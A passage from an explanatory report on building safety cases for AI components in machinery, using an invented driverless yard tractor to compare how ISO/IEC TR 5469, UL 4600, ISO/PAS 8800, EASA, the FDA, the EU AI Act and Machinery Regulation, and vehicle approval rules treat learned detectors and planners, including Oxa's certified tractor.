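Zhao's framework automates part of this work. When a file changes, it follows the recorded dependencies and rechecks only the assertions that depend on that file. It would skip the lens check unless somebody had recorded that the acceptable amount of blur depends on the model.

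The testing in the first row of the table takes the most time. At two encounters an hour, 6,000 encounters take 3,000 hours, which is about eight months if the tractor works 12 daylight hours a day. If the supplier released a new model every three months and withdrew the old one, the makers would never finish testing. They need an agreement that keeps each version available for long enough.

They could also record the camera's pictures during each encounter and test the next model on them. This test is fair up to the point where the tractor reacts to the person, because until then a different model would have received the same pictures. Replaying 6,000 recordings might take hours instead of months.

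The recordings become less useful each time the makers use them to choose between models. A model that only just exceeds the permitted miss rate has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the makers tried 14 such models, and the results were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one would pass. The makers therefore need to keep some recordings for a final test of the chosen model, and replace them after each use.

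## What do standards and laws require a safety case to cover?

The yard tractor's makers can work out their own trusted base, but they must also satisfy standards and laws that set different boundaries for what the safety case must cover. International guidance sorts AI by what it can affect, while European product law starts from the purpose its maker gives it. The rules for approving driverless cars mostly concern how the whole vehicle behaves.

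### Sorting AI by its use

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly, such as the tractor's guard. Established standards in this field barely deal with AI, and some forbid it. In 2024 the standards organisations ISO and IEC published guidance, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It gives an example of a scheme with six usage levels. Applied to the tractor, they work roughly as follows:

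- Level A1: the AI is inside a safety-related system and can make that system's decisions automatically. The learned obstacle detector is here if the safety claim counts on it to find a worker on a raised tail lift.
- Level A2: the AI is inside such a system but cannot make its decisions. An example would be a network that checks the lidar's signal for dirt and warns the mechanic.
- Level B1: developers use the AI only while building the system, and the function they build with it can decide automatically. This fits an AI agent that writes the guard's program.
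- Level B2: developers use the AI only while building the system, and the resulting function makes no automatic decisions. The agent might write the program for a gauge that shows brake pressure to the operator.
- Level C: the AI is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly. The learned planner belongs here, and so does the detector if the claim takes no credit for it.
- Level D: the AI is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because the makers have segregated it and controlled its behaviour. A network that forecasts lorry arrivals for the yard office would qualify if it has no connection to the tractor.

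The scheme also has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards, but those standards are not enough for Class II or III. Engineers can identify additional methods that are sufficient for Class II, but not for Class III. A single component may contain technology from several classes. For example, the software library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

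At Level D, ordinary risk-reduction methods are enough for a component of any class. At the other five levels, a Class II component needs an appropriate set of further requirements. The makers work these out for three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from people, and producing outputs. The scheme therefore covers training data and background knowledge through the component that uses them. For a Class III component at those levels, the guidance gives no known way to reduce the risk enough.

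### Why the planner is not at Level D

The planner matches the guidance's example of Level C, which is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. This is true even though the membership test put the planner outside the trusted base for the claim about people, which might suggest Level D.

Suppose the guard fails once in every 1,000 times it has to stop the tractor. If the planner keeps to quiet lanes, where the guard has to stop for someone once in 100 hours, the tractor hits someone about once in 100,000 hours. If a retrained planner takes a short cut past the canteen, where the unchanged guard has to stop for someone once an hour, the tractor hits someone about once in 1,000 hours.

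The membership test gives the same result when makers apply it strictly to a claim about a rate. Earlier calculations took the number of encounters as given, but a planner that may do anything could increase that number by seeking people out. The planner stays outside the trusted base only if the guard is good enough for the highest demand rate the planner could cause, or if something else limits that rate, such as locked gates between the lanes and the canteen.

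At Level C, the planner could not keep learning in service, because the scheme allows this only at Level D. Winther and Fredriksen counted such learning among the main benefits of a guard. If the planner is Class III, the scheme has no route for it at Level C, however good the guard is. Its makers would then have to argue that it is Class II or limit its influence until they could claim Level D.

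The scheme classifies only AI, so the site map and the update service have no usage level. Because a fault in either could still make the claim false, the makers have to cover them under the ordinary standards. The scheme also deals only with protective functions. It gives no method for AI used in the two other recognised means of reducing risk, inherently safe design (such as a low top speed) and information for users.

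### From guidance to requirements

A technical report such as TR 5469 informs engineers but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, the working group combines experts on AI and on functional safety. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, describes the first part as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. TR 5469 mentions using AI only to design and develop safety functions, but the first part of TS 22440 also covers using it to verify them. A model that generates tests for the guard would therefore clearly fall within its scope.

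The specification is unfinished. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence*, a Serbian standards page. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which applies the usage levels, still described the specification as under development.

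### Cars, aircraft and medical devices

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case for the whole product. It lists many topics for the case to address, including machine learning, maps, tools, maintenance and the people involved. Makers can leave out many of these if they record a good reason. The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so a case can address every topic and still make a weak claim.

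ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and works alongside two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of AI that estimates a battery's charge, ISO 26262 deals with faults in hardware and software, ISO 21448 with functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken, and ISO/PAS 8800 with the AI system and its models. Engineers first decide which parts ISO 26262 still applies to unchanged, then assign safety requirements to the AI system. ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving as a whole and, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety evidence and validation.

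For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 that calls for "learning assurance". Applicants must define the conditions in which a learned part will work, justify the data, control the training and show that the result generalises to new inputs. The amount of evidence depends on how critical the function is. The guidance excludes parts that keep learning in service. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this work. ASTM F3269 instead allows an unassured part to be used in flight if an assured monitor guards against its errors.

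Under its 2020 policy on products with multiple functions, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a product's medical function and may examine how the unreviewed functions affect it. For example, if a bedside monitor raises alarms about heart rhythm and also runs a learned program that plans nurses' shifts, the FDA wouldn't review the quality of the shift plans. But the manufacturer would have to consider whether the program could delay an alarm by using too much processor time. This resembles innocuity in aviation, and it means that a safety case may still have to address a function that the regulator doesn't review.

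### The "safety component" in European law

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. An AI system built into a product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the law on that product requires a third party to assess the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, narrows the meaning of "safety component". According to its explanatory recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance do not have a safety function, even when they operate inside a regulated product.

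By this test, the tractor's planner has no safety function, because its makers intend it to move trailers. Yet the claim that trailers never tip over on corners depends on the planner. A definition based on purpose can miss a part whose failure would injure someone. The Act's 2024 definition had a second test, which covered components whose failure endangers people or property. The recital on safety components doesn't discuss this second test, but makers who want to exclude a planner would be wise to check it against both tests. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems.

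The Omnibus also postponed the duties. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. National Law Review lists machinery among these products. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies earlier, from 20 January 2027.

According to *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026), the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to take part in assessing safety components that use machine learning before they are sold. A notified body is an independent organisation authorised by a national authority. It can examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's quality system, or inspect each unit.

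The regulation applies this requirement to machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", a term that neither law defines. If the term means learning while in service, a detector whose weights are frozen before delivery might be exempt. If it includes any behaviour that comes from training, the frozen detector needs a notified body too. The second reading protects people better, because freezing the weights does not correct a detector that has learned to overlook crouching people.

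Assessors under the AI Act can examine a learned component more closely than most regulators can. Locherer and colleagues describe a procedure in which assessors may obtain the data sets and the model, request more evidence, and require retraining. A maker who buys a general-purpose model would need the supplier's cooperation to comply. Locherer and colleagues also recommend a safety case for these assessments, because a checklist can't show that a particular network is good enough for a particular use.

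They wrote before the Omnibus, which also amends the Machinery Regulation and the aviation regulation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The tractor's makers therefore have to check how the amended laws divide the assessment. According to the Omnibus recitals, a product with high-risk AI does not automatically need assessment by a notified body if the product's own law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards.

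### Approving the behaviour of the whole car

The AI Act mostly doesn't apply directly to road vehicles. The EU instead approves automated driving systems under Regulation 2022/1426. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) finds that this regulation deals with systems nobody can fully inspect by limiting their operating conditions, testing the behaviour of the whole system in set scenarios rather than the mechanisms of particular components, and relying heavily on road testing and on monitoring after sale.

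Testing the whole vehicle can expose bad interactions between components that each work as specified, and it doesn't require the authority to interpret a network's weights. But a few hundred scenario tests provide little evidence about rare failures. A pass also doesn't show whether the car stopped because its learned detector found the pedestrian or because a simpler emergency brake reacted at the last moment. The regulation does require manufacturers to document their safety concept for the authority to audit, so the authority gets some information about the components.

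Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainties and that the public has become the subject of a continuing experiment. Some of this is unavoidable, but it makes the safety argument before sale more important. If a carmaker relies on cars already on the road to reveal remaining dangers, its safety case has to explain why the first cars are acceptably safe and how quickly the carmaker would notice if they weren't.

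Other authorities also start from the whole vehicle. According to Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, UN members have agreed on approval rules under which automated cars are expected to be at least as safe as a human driver. The article calls the demands on the cars' driving skill modest.

Britain's draft Statement of Safety Principles, as summarised in ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), includes obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the principles but wants clear definitions, objective measures and practical requirements for evidence. Without these, two manufacturers could both claim that their cars behave "predictably" but mean different things.

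China plans to introduce safety requirements for automated driving in July 2027. The engineer Li Jun of Tsinghua University describes them in *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Sina Auto (新浪汽车). Manufacturers will be legally required to report on vehicles in service and will need a system for managing safety after deployment. Li thinks Chinese, UN and American regulations are converging on safety cases. He wants manufacturers to explain why a car is safe within its operating conditions, what data support the argument, which premises it depends on and what risk remains. To explain the premises, manufacturers would have to include maps and braking figures in the case, even though no separate rule mentions them.

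Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering argued in a 2022 article for KAN, a German body concerned with safety standards, that laws should concentrate on top-level claims rather than on detailed requirements for components. A detailed requirement may play no part in a particular system's safety argument, and meeting it then costs money without reducing the risk. A rule on the variety of the tractor's training pictures would add little if the guard were sufficient on its own. But if the claim depends on the detector, the same rule could expose a gap that a few hundred scenario tests would miss.

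### Oxa's certified tractor

On 9 December 2026, news appeared that TÜV SÜD, a German testing organisation, had certified a driverless terminal tractor from the British company Oxa under the new Machinery Regulation. The product is very like the invented tractor. Browning (2026), in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, reports that TÜV SÜD assessed the AI functions that perceive the surroundings and avoid collisions, as well as the protections against cyberattack. The tractor is the first machinery TÜV SÜD has certified in which AI performs safety functions.

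Under the ISO and IEC scheme, this AI would probably be Level A1, because the tractor's safety depends on it. Paul Newman, Oxa's chief executive, told Browning that from January, machinery that relies on machine learning for safety "can no longer be self-declared" by its manufacturer. He evidently reads the regulation as covering all such machinery, whether or not it keeps learning in service.

Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) adds that Oxa takes responsibility for the complete vehicle, including the sensors, computers and driving software. The certificate applies to a specified configuration. Operators must still assess the risks at their own sites, so someone other than the manufacturer is responsible for the fence, the lanes and staff training. If an operator opens a new row of bays, as the invented yard manager did, the product certificate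 does not assure that the map is up to date.

Neither account states a tolerable collision rate, the operating conditions, or how often the AI may miss a person. Neither explains how TÜV SÜD tested the networks, or whether an emergency brake with conventional sensing backs them up. The significance of Oxa's certificate depends heavily on whether there is such a brake, because with an independent one the AI could miss people far more often and the system could still meet the same safety claim. Business Quarter mentions tools that check each software release before deployment, but not which changes would require a new assessment.

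Oxa makes a stronger claim on its website than the news reports do, promising in *Self-driving vehicle technology for industrial autonomy* that every decision by its AI can be traced to the company's design decisions. This describes good engineering practice if it means that each network has a documented purpose and limits. If it means that engineers can explain why a network detected or missed a particular person, it would go well beyond what interpretability researchers can generally do, and the page gives no evidence that Oxa can do this.

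The exact wording of a certificate can also matter. Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (July 2025) reported that another driverless terminal tractor had been certified under the old Machinery Directive. TÜV SÜD (2025) described its work more narrowly, as an assessment of Fernride's safety and cybersecurity concept that prepared the way for further steps towards conformity. Buyers of either tractor would do well to read the certificate and ask for the safety case behind it.

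### Where the instruments disagree

| Instrument | Unit assessed | Learned parts | Data and knowledge | How a part may be excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Each use of AI in or near a safety function | Requirements depend on usage level and class | Properties for the data and knowledge stages | Segregation and control of its behaviour |
| UL 4600 | Whole autonomous product | The safety case addresses machine learning | The safety case addresses maps and training data | A recorded reason, for many listed items |
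| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI system in a road vehicle | Safety requirements and an assurance argument | Requirements for data sets | Engineers assign it no safety requirement |
| EASA guidance | Aircraft function and its learned part | Learning assurance, in proportion to criticality | Justified data and defined operating conditions | No safety effect; less critical parts need less evidence |
| FDA multiple-function policy | Medical function under review | No separate rule | Effects of shared data on the reviewed function | FDA doesn't review it, but the maker assesses its effects |
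| EU AI Act | AI system that is a safety component | Risk management, documentation and quality system | Data governance; assessors may obtain data sets | The maker shows that it is not a safety component |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machine, or a safety component sold separately | Notified body for "self-evolving" safety functions | Technical file describes data and testing | It performs no safety function |
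| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Automated driving system in a vehicle | Scenario tests of the whole system | Defined operating conditions | No exclusion from the whole-system tests |

The instruments classify the planner differently. Under the ISO and IEC scheme, it needs further requirements at Level C. Under the recital in the Omnibus, it probably has no safety function. It is fully involved when an authority tests how a car drives. The instruments also differ on learning in service. EASA's guidance does not cover it, the ISO and IEC scheme confines it to Level D, and the Machinery Regulation has a procedure for safety functions whose behaviour evolves.

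Suppose the tractor's makers also want to sell a driverless lorry for public roads, with the same detector and planner. They can reuse their records of how they trained the detector and their checks on the labels. If the lorry keeps the same computers, they can also reuse the proof that the planner can't disturb the guard. They have to start the hazard analysis again, because the lorry will meet cyclists, junctions and emergency vehicles.

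The safety argument for the guard changes too. At 80 kilometres an hour, with the same response time of 0.4 seconds and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the lorry needs about 58 metres to stop, compared with the tractor's 7. Its guard would need to detect people much further away, and stopping in the lane might itself cause a crash.

The planner needs the most new work. In the yard, the makers only had to argue that the guard contained the planner and that the planner didn't put the tractor in people's way too often. On the road, the safety claim includes obeying traffic rules and behaving predictably. An emergency brake can't ensure either, so the makers have to show that the planner itself drives well.

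Manufacturers would have to present much the same facts about the detector twice, once to a notified body that examines it as a safety component and once in an argument about the whole vehicle. Under the Omnibus recitals, the Commission should request standards that would let manufacturers satisfy the AI Act and the law on their product together. Such standards could reduce the paperwork, but 6,000 encounters with dock workers would still not represent pedestrians on a public road.
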